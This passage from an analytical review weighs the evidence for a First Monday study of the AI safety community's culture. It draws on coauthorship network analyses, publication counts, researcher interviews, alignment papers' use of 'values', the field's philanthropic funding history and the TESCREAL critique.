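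Ford interviewed people in and around the field and reached a similar criticism without citing the five authors, which lends their argument some support. The article also complicates Ahmed's worry about sponsored journalism. Ford discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so a donor helped pay for an attack on its own field. But one article can't show that sponsors never influence coverage, and Ford addresses the appeal for reform to people who already think the stakes may be enormous.

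Some readers of Transformer objected. One thought most of the critique was "a few years out of date". Before ChatGPT, this reader said, training programs recruited among effective altruists because that was where the interested people were, but they now advertise on LinkedIn. Another wrote that most participants in MATS, a large research training program, publish at mainstream conferences, and that the British government's AI security institute had attracted so many academics that a £15 million grant could pay for only half the projects it wanted to support. But someone who runs an AI safety program agreed with Ford that the field moves too fast to check its assumptions.

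The objection about dates is a bigger problem for the First Monday paper than for Ford, because the paper started from grants made in 2022, when the field was smaller and depended more on a few donors. The paper may describe that period correctly but be a poor guide to 2026. Even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has changed course. Its circle had long treated persuading the public as a distraction, but in March 2026 its president, Nate Soares, spoke at a San Francisco protest against the AI race, according to Transformer.

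### Press and academic uptake

The Washington Post's 2023 report on elite universities, the most prominent press coverage connected with the study, appeared before the study did. As Ahmed describes it, students who start AI safety groups gain access to a network of philanthropies, fellowships and boot camps, and then to companies where a job in alignment might pay $400,000. The report brought the subject to far more people than First Monday could. But the researchers' own work helped inspire the report, so it doesn't independently confirm their findings.

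Later writers have sometimes stated the paper's claims more strongly than it did. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites Ahmed and her colleagues for the claim that an epistemic culture "drives much of today's research" and policymaking. They had written only that the community's claims were gaining influence.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, by Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University, makes the most practical use of the study. In summarizing the study, Navaie calls it an ethnography and mentions the forums, forecasting and prizes, but leaves out career advice, which is how the study connects what people believe to where they work. Navaie also credits the study's authors with identifying the risk of an "epistemic monoculture". In their abstract and introduction, they make the milder claim that recruitment and research reinforce each other.

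Navaie then proposes rules based on the observations. Where the community relies on reputation, researchers would have to release their code and data and let an independent team try to break any major safety result. Where members informally share ideas on forums, they would have to publish their research materials. A named committee would have to justify any exceptions for dangerous information. Researchers would also have to declare their funding and conflicts of interest, which is roughly what Ahmed wanted when she complained about disclosure.

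Navaie checked ten alignment papers to see how far current practice falls short. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, although nine discussed their limitations openly. Only one person judged the papers, and with a sample of ten, the true share with outside checks could be as high as 28%. Navaie acknowledges that independent replication is uncommon in mainstream AI research, so the result doesn't show that AI safety is worse. Navaie proposes that funders set aside 5 to 10% of their safety research budgets for teams that try to refute prominent findings.

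## How other evidence bears on the study's claims

Navaie judged only ten papers, but other researchers have sorted thousands, interviewed people in the field and traced its funding. Although none of them set out to test the First Monday paper, their results bear on several of its claims. Those results depend heavily on which work counts as AI safety, and the researchers disagree about that.

### Who works with whom

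If AI safety is a close-knit community, its members should mostly write papers with each other. Roytburg and Miller (2025) looked for this pattern in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve computer science conferences between 2020 and 2025, kept those that used at least one of 216 safety or ethics keywords, and had a language model discard the irrelevant ones, which left 6,442. They then linked every pair of authors who had written a paper together, ignoring people with only one paper in the set. Homophily, the share of links that joined two people from the same field, was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety researchers alone, and 68.2% for ethics researchers.

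The overall figure is higher than both of the others because a link between the two fields counts once in the overall figure but counts against each field in the separate ones. Suppose 277 links join two safety researchers, 214 join two ethics researchers, and 100 join one of each. Then 491 of the 591 links (83.1%) stay within a field. Safety researchers take part in 377 links, of which 277 (73.5%) are with each other. For ethics researchers, it is 214 out of 314 (68.2%). So about a quarter of safety researchers' links are with ethics researchers, which is less insular than "83.1%" suggests. Random pairing between two groups of equal size would put about 50% of links within a field.

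The labels are a problem, however. An author counted as purely safety only if none of their papers used an ethics keyword, and 51% of the repeat authors were "mixed". By this rule, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author could never have written a paper together, because the shared paper would have made one of them mixed. The cross-field links must therefore involve mixed authors whom Roytburg and Miller assigned to one side without explaining how. Co-authors also get their labels partly from the papers they wrote together, which raises homophily. The fields are probably somewhat separate, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

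A less prominent but more useful result is that 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers are connected by a chain of at most five co-authorships, compared with 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each field and 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. Safety is the more tightly knit field, as one would expect from the First Monday paper. But two random ethics researchers are less likely to be connected this way than an ethics researcher and a safety researcher, so ethics is hardly a rival camp of the same kind.

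### What safety researchers publish

In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Serena Oduro examined what the two fields study. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract, and identified 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when it overtook the number of ethics papers.

Only 28 of the safety papers (1.3%) were mainly about the topics closest to catastrophic risk: hidden scheming by models, tests for dangerous capabilities, controlling untrustworthy models, and biological weapons. Almost three quarters were about interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), or training models to behave as intended.

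This could mean that most safety researchers aren't very interested in catastrophe. It could also mean that the researchers who are interested publish elsewhere. Silva and Oduro left out preprints and workshops, and the First Monday paper describes a community that shares its work on forums. The 1.3% is also somewhat misleading because each paper is counted under only one main topic. Someone who fears extinction may well study interpretability in the hope of catching a deceptive model, and the resulting paper would count as interpretability. A researcher could test these explanations by checking how many of the conference authors also post on the forums or have received grants from longtermist funders.

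The growth in numbers is harder to reconcile with the First Monday paper. About 85% of the safety papers appeared in 2024 or 2025, well after the grants the five authors began with, and all of them passed ordinary peer review. Forum approval may still replace outside review for some work, but a large and growing part of the field now goes through both or through outside review alone.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, went further and argued that existential risk shouldn't define the field. They searched two academic databases up to November 2023, added papers by following citations from 11 influential works, and reviewed the 383 papers that met their criteria. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, for example how to keep a classifier accurate when some of its training examples are mislabeled. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh see this work as a continuation of the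 safety engineering that keeps planes from crashing. They also worry that associating AI safety with extinction puts off people who would otherwise support it.

Their review is good evidence that many people work on safe AI without belonging to the community in the First Monday paper. It provides little evidence about that community, because it leaves out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two of the community's main meeting places. The search terms also included "robust", so the review was bound to include many papers on robustness.

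Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those in Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship study. The two sets mostly matched on ethics, but only 27.3% of the papers Roytburg and Miller labeled as safety met Silva and Oduro's narrower definition, which covers highly capable systems and catastrophic risk. Most of the rest were about reliability or general machine learning. The homophily figures therefore describe a much wider group than the one Ahmed, Wang and their colleagues studied.

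### Is AI ethics as closed?

The First Monday paper has no comparison group. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) provide the closest substitute in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They then used a language model to score how much each paper engaged with the other field.

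The ethics field appeared at least as closed as the safety field. Among ethics papers, 75% never mentioned safety, while 60% of safety papers never mentioned ethics. Ethics papers were also more than four times as likely to reject the other field's outlook outright, though very few papers in either field did (1.48% against 0.34%). About 95% of all the papers didn't seriously engage with the other field.

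Mentioning another field is a weak test of openness. A paper on biased credit scoring has no particular reason to discuss runaway AI, and a safety paper can mention fairness even if its authors have read nothing about it. The scores are also somewhat unreliable. The researchers checked 272 papers themselves, and at first their agreement with the model on engagement was only moderate, at 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.68 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own answers, so the higher figure doesn't measure independent agreement.

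Silva and Oduro's data on where researchers publish give a different impression. About two thirds of ethics papers appeared at general AI conferences, but only 63 of the 2,182 safety papers appeared at the three ethics conferences. Ethics researchers are far more likely to publish where safety researchers do than the reverse. This may have more to do with prestige than with openness, since computer scientists build their careers by publishing at the general conferences.

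None of this evidence covers reading groups, job boards or funders, the main subjects of the First Monday paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that an equivalent study of AI ethics is "largely lacking". It is fair to say that AI safety recruits through its own institutions, but claiming that it does so more than its critics do would require such a study.

### What researchers say when asked

Interviews can reveal beliefs that papers leave out. The 17 conversations in *Big Picture AI Safety* took place between March 2023 and February 2024, at about the time the five authors were writing. The interviewer found more opposition to the standard views than expected. Seven people at least partly accepted the usual story in which a misaligned AI seizes control, and two explicitly rejected it. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble existing language models, while four expected something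 quite different. Three thought that campaigning for a pause in AI development was a mistake, and one supported it.

These numbers are small, and people who didn't raise a topic may have had views on it. The interviewer also picked participants partly for their diversity of opinion, which probably exaggerates the disagreement. On the other hand, everyone interviewed already took existential risk from AI somewhat seriously, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was available.

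Still, the interviews fit a community that disagrees about the answers to a shared question better than one with a single clear set of beliefs. Eight of the 17 interviewees called the field too insular, and four said that many members adopt the opinions of a few leaders instead of thinking for themselves. One, Alex Turner, complained of "hero worship". The interviews therefore support the First Monday paper's point about reliance on trust more than its point about shared values.

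A more recent survey suggests that some of the separation is unrelated to ideology. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 about why the field so rarely runs studies with human participants. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines significantly less than researchers who study society or governance, and they valued human studies less.

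But respondents rated lack of time as the biggest obstacle, followed by lack of money. One interviewee had to abandon a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI after losing a grant. Another put the cost of a purely computational paper at under $1,000. A young researcher who needs publications will therefore probably stick to computational work, whatever they think about the far future. Some supervisors also discourage work on social questions. One student described an advisor who only wanted to improve benchmark scores and achieve AGI, so the student was quietly adding social questions to what still looked like an ordinary AI doctorate.

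The respondents disagreed less about the risks themselves. Researchers from different disciplines gave similar ratings to four scenarios, and on the whole they rated human extinction among the more serious ones. However, Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together, so people who strongly dislike the other side probably weren't there.

### What alignment papers mean by "values"

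Ahmed has also studied the content of the research. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read papers on aligning AI with human values to find out what their authors took values to be. They started from four highly cited papers, found 576 that cited them, and kept 94 in which values were a central concern. At least two team members answered 13 questions about each paper.

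By their count, 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, 91% didn't specify whose values they meant, and 82% used preferences in place of values. The use of preferences follows from the standard training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers from a model and pick the better one, and developers then train the model to produce answers that would win such comparisons. The method requires people's choices but no account of why they made them. Some researchers did say whose preferences they used. The OpenAI researchers who applied the method to GPT-3 wrote that they had aligned it to the preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers" rather than to human values in general.

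The headline figure is less certain than it looks. The readers' chance-corrected agreement on whether a paper defined values was only 0.22, which is low for what should be one of the easier questions. Smart and colleagues report raw agreement of around 85% overall, but the 15 percentages in their table average about 70%.

Even so, the finding partly supports the First Monday paper. If dozens of research teams leave the same basic term undefined, outside readers such as philosophers and anthropologists probably had little say in the work. The support isn't independent, because Ahmed co-wrote both papers. Smart and colleagues also trace the shared assumptions to a different source, economics, and in particular to the idea that people's choices reveal what they want and that a rational agent maximizes it. Economists and computer scientists learn this as students, whether or not they have any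 contact with effective altruism.

### Where the money came from

The field's funding history is some of the best evidence for the First Monday paper's claims. According to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a few private donors supported the field until Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015 and Open Philanthropy began its AI program in 2016. By 2023 Open Philanthropy had made $330 million in grants. The money paid for conferences, fellowships and the training of young researchers, and it kept organizations such as MIRI going, which is what the five authors mean by field-building.

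The history also suggests an innocent explanation for the reliance on trust. When the first donors arrived, AI safety had no university programs, degrees or track records by which to judge competence, so donors relied on the judgment of people they knew. A new field may have no better option, although this justification weakens as the field matures.

Shared funding didn't produce a shared strategy, however. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and people in the field still argue about it. Critics say the grant helped OpenAI speed up AI progress and so made the world more dangerous. Defenders answer that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have bought some influence over its attention to safety. Neither side can prove its case, because nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done without the money. Campos and Schiff report similar disputes over whether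 Anthropic does more good than harm. Donors' disagreement over whether the leading AI companies are helping or hurting suggests that they aren't managing a single coordinated project.

### Ancestry and membership

The ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, also writing in First Monday in April 2024, made the much bolder claim that the movement to build and control superintelligent AI descends from a set of related ideologies. They named this set the "TESCREAL bundle": transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They traced these ideologies to the eugenics of the early twentieth century, which ranked people by intelligence. Ahmed, Wang and their colleagues describe what people in AI safety do now, so their account doesn't depend on whether this genealogy is right.

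Part of the genealogy is right. Campos and Schiff agree that transhumanism, which welcomes a "post-human" future, shaped the first organizations to study AI risk. But they also say that from 2015 onward power shifted to people with different views about how hard the problem was and how to work on it.

The main objection is that an idea's origins don't settle what its current holders believe, let alone whether they are right. Eugenicists contributed a great deal to modern statistics, and nobody thinks this discredits a clinical trial. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also list the belief that all safety researchers are committed to strong longtermism among the "oversimplified narratives" that persist when researchers in the two fields ignore each other.

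Silva and Oduro use the genealogy to explain why only eight of their 2,182 safety papers mentioned race and none named Black communities. They acknowledge that their definitions classified most work on social bias as ethics, which partly explains the low count. So they also checked the wording of all 254 papers that focused on race, and only three described racial harm as a matter of safety. This is solid evidence that researchers treat racism as a problem outside AI safety, but poor evidence that eugenics is the reason. Silva and Oduro didn't check how often ordinary machine learning papers mention race, so safety researchers may simply have picked up the habits of computer science.

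The field's intellectual origins are also a bad guide to who belongs to it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a broad definition, on which AI safety is any work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They acknowledge that many people in the field talk as if it were narrower, which they consider unfortunate. By their definition, someone who tests hiring software for bias and has never read Bostrom works in AI safety, regardless of what the field's founders believed.
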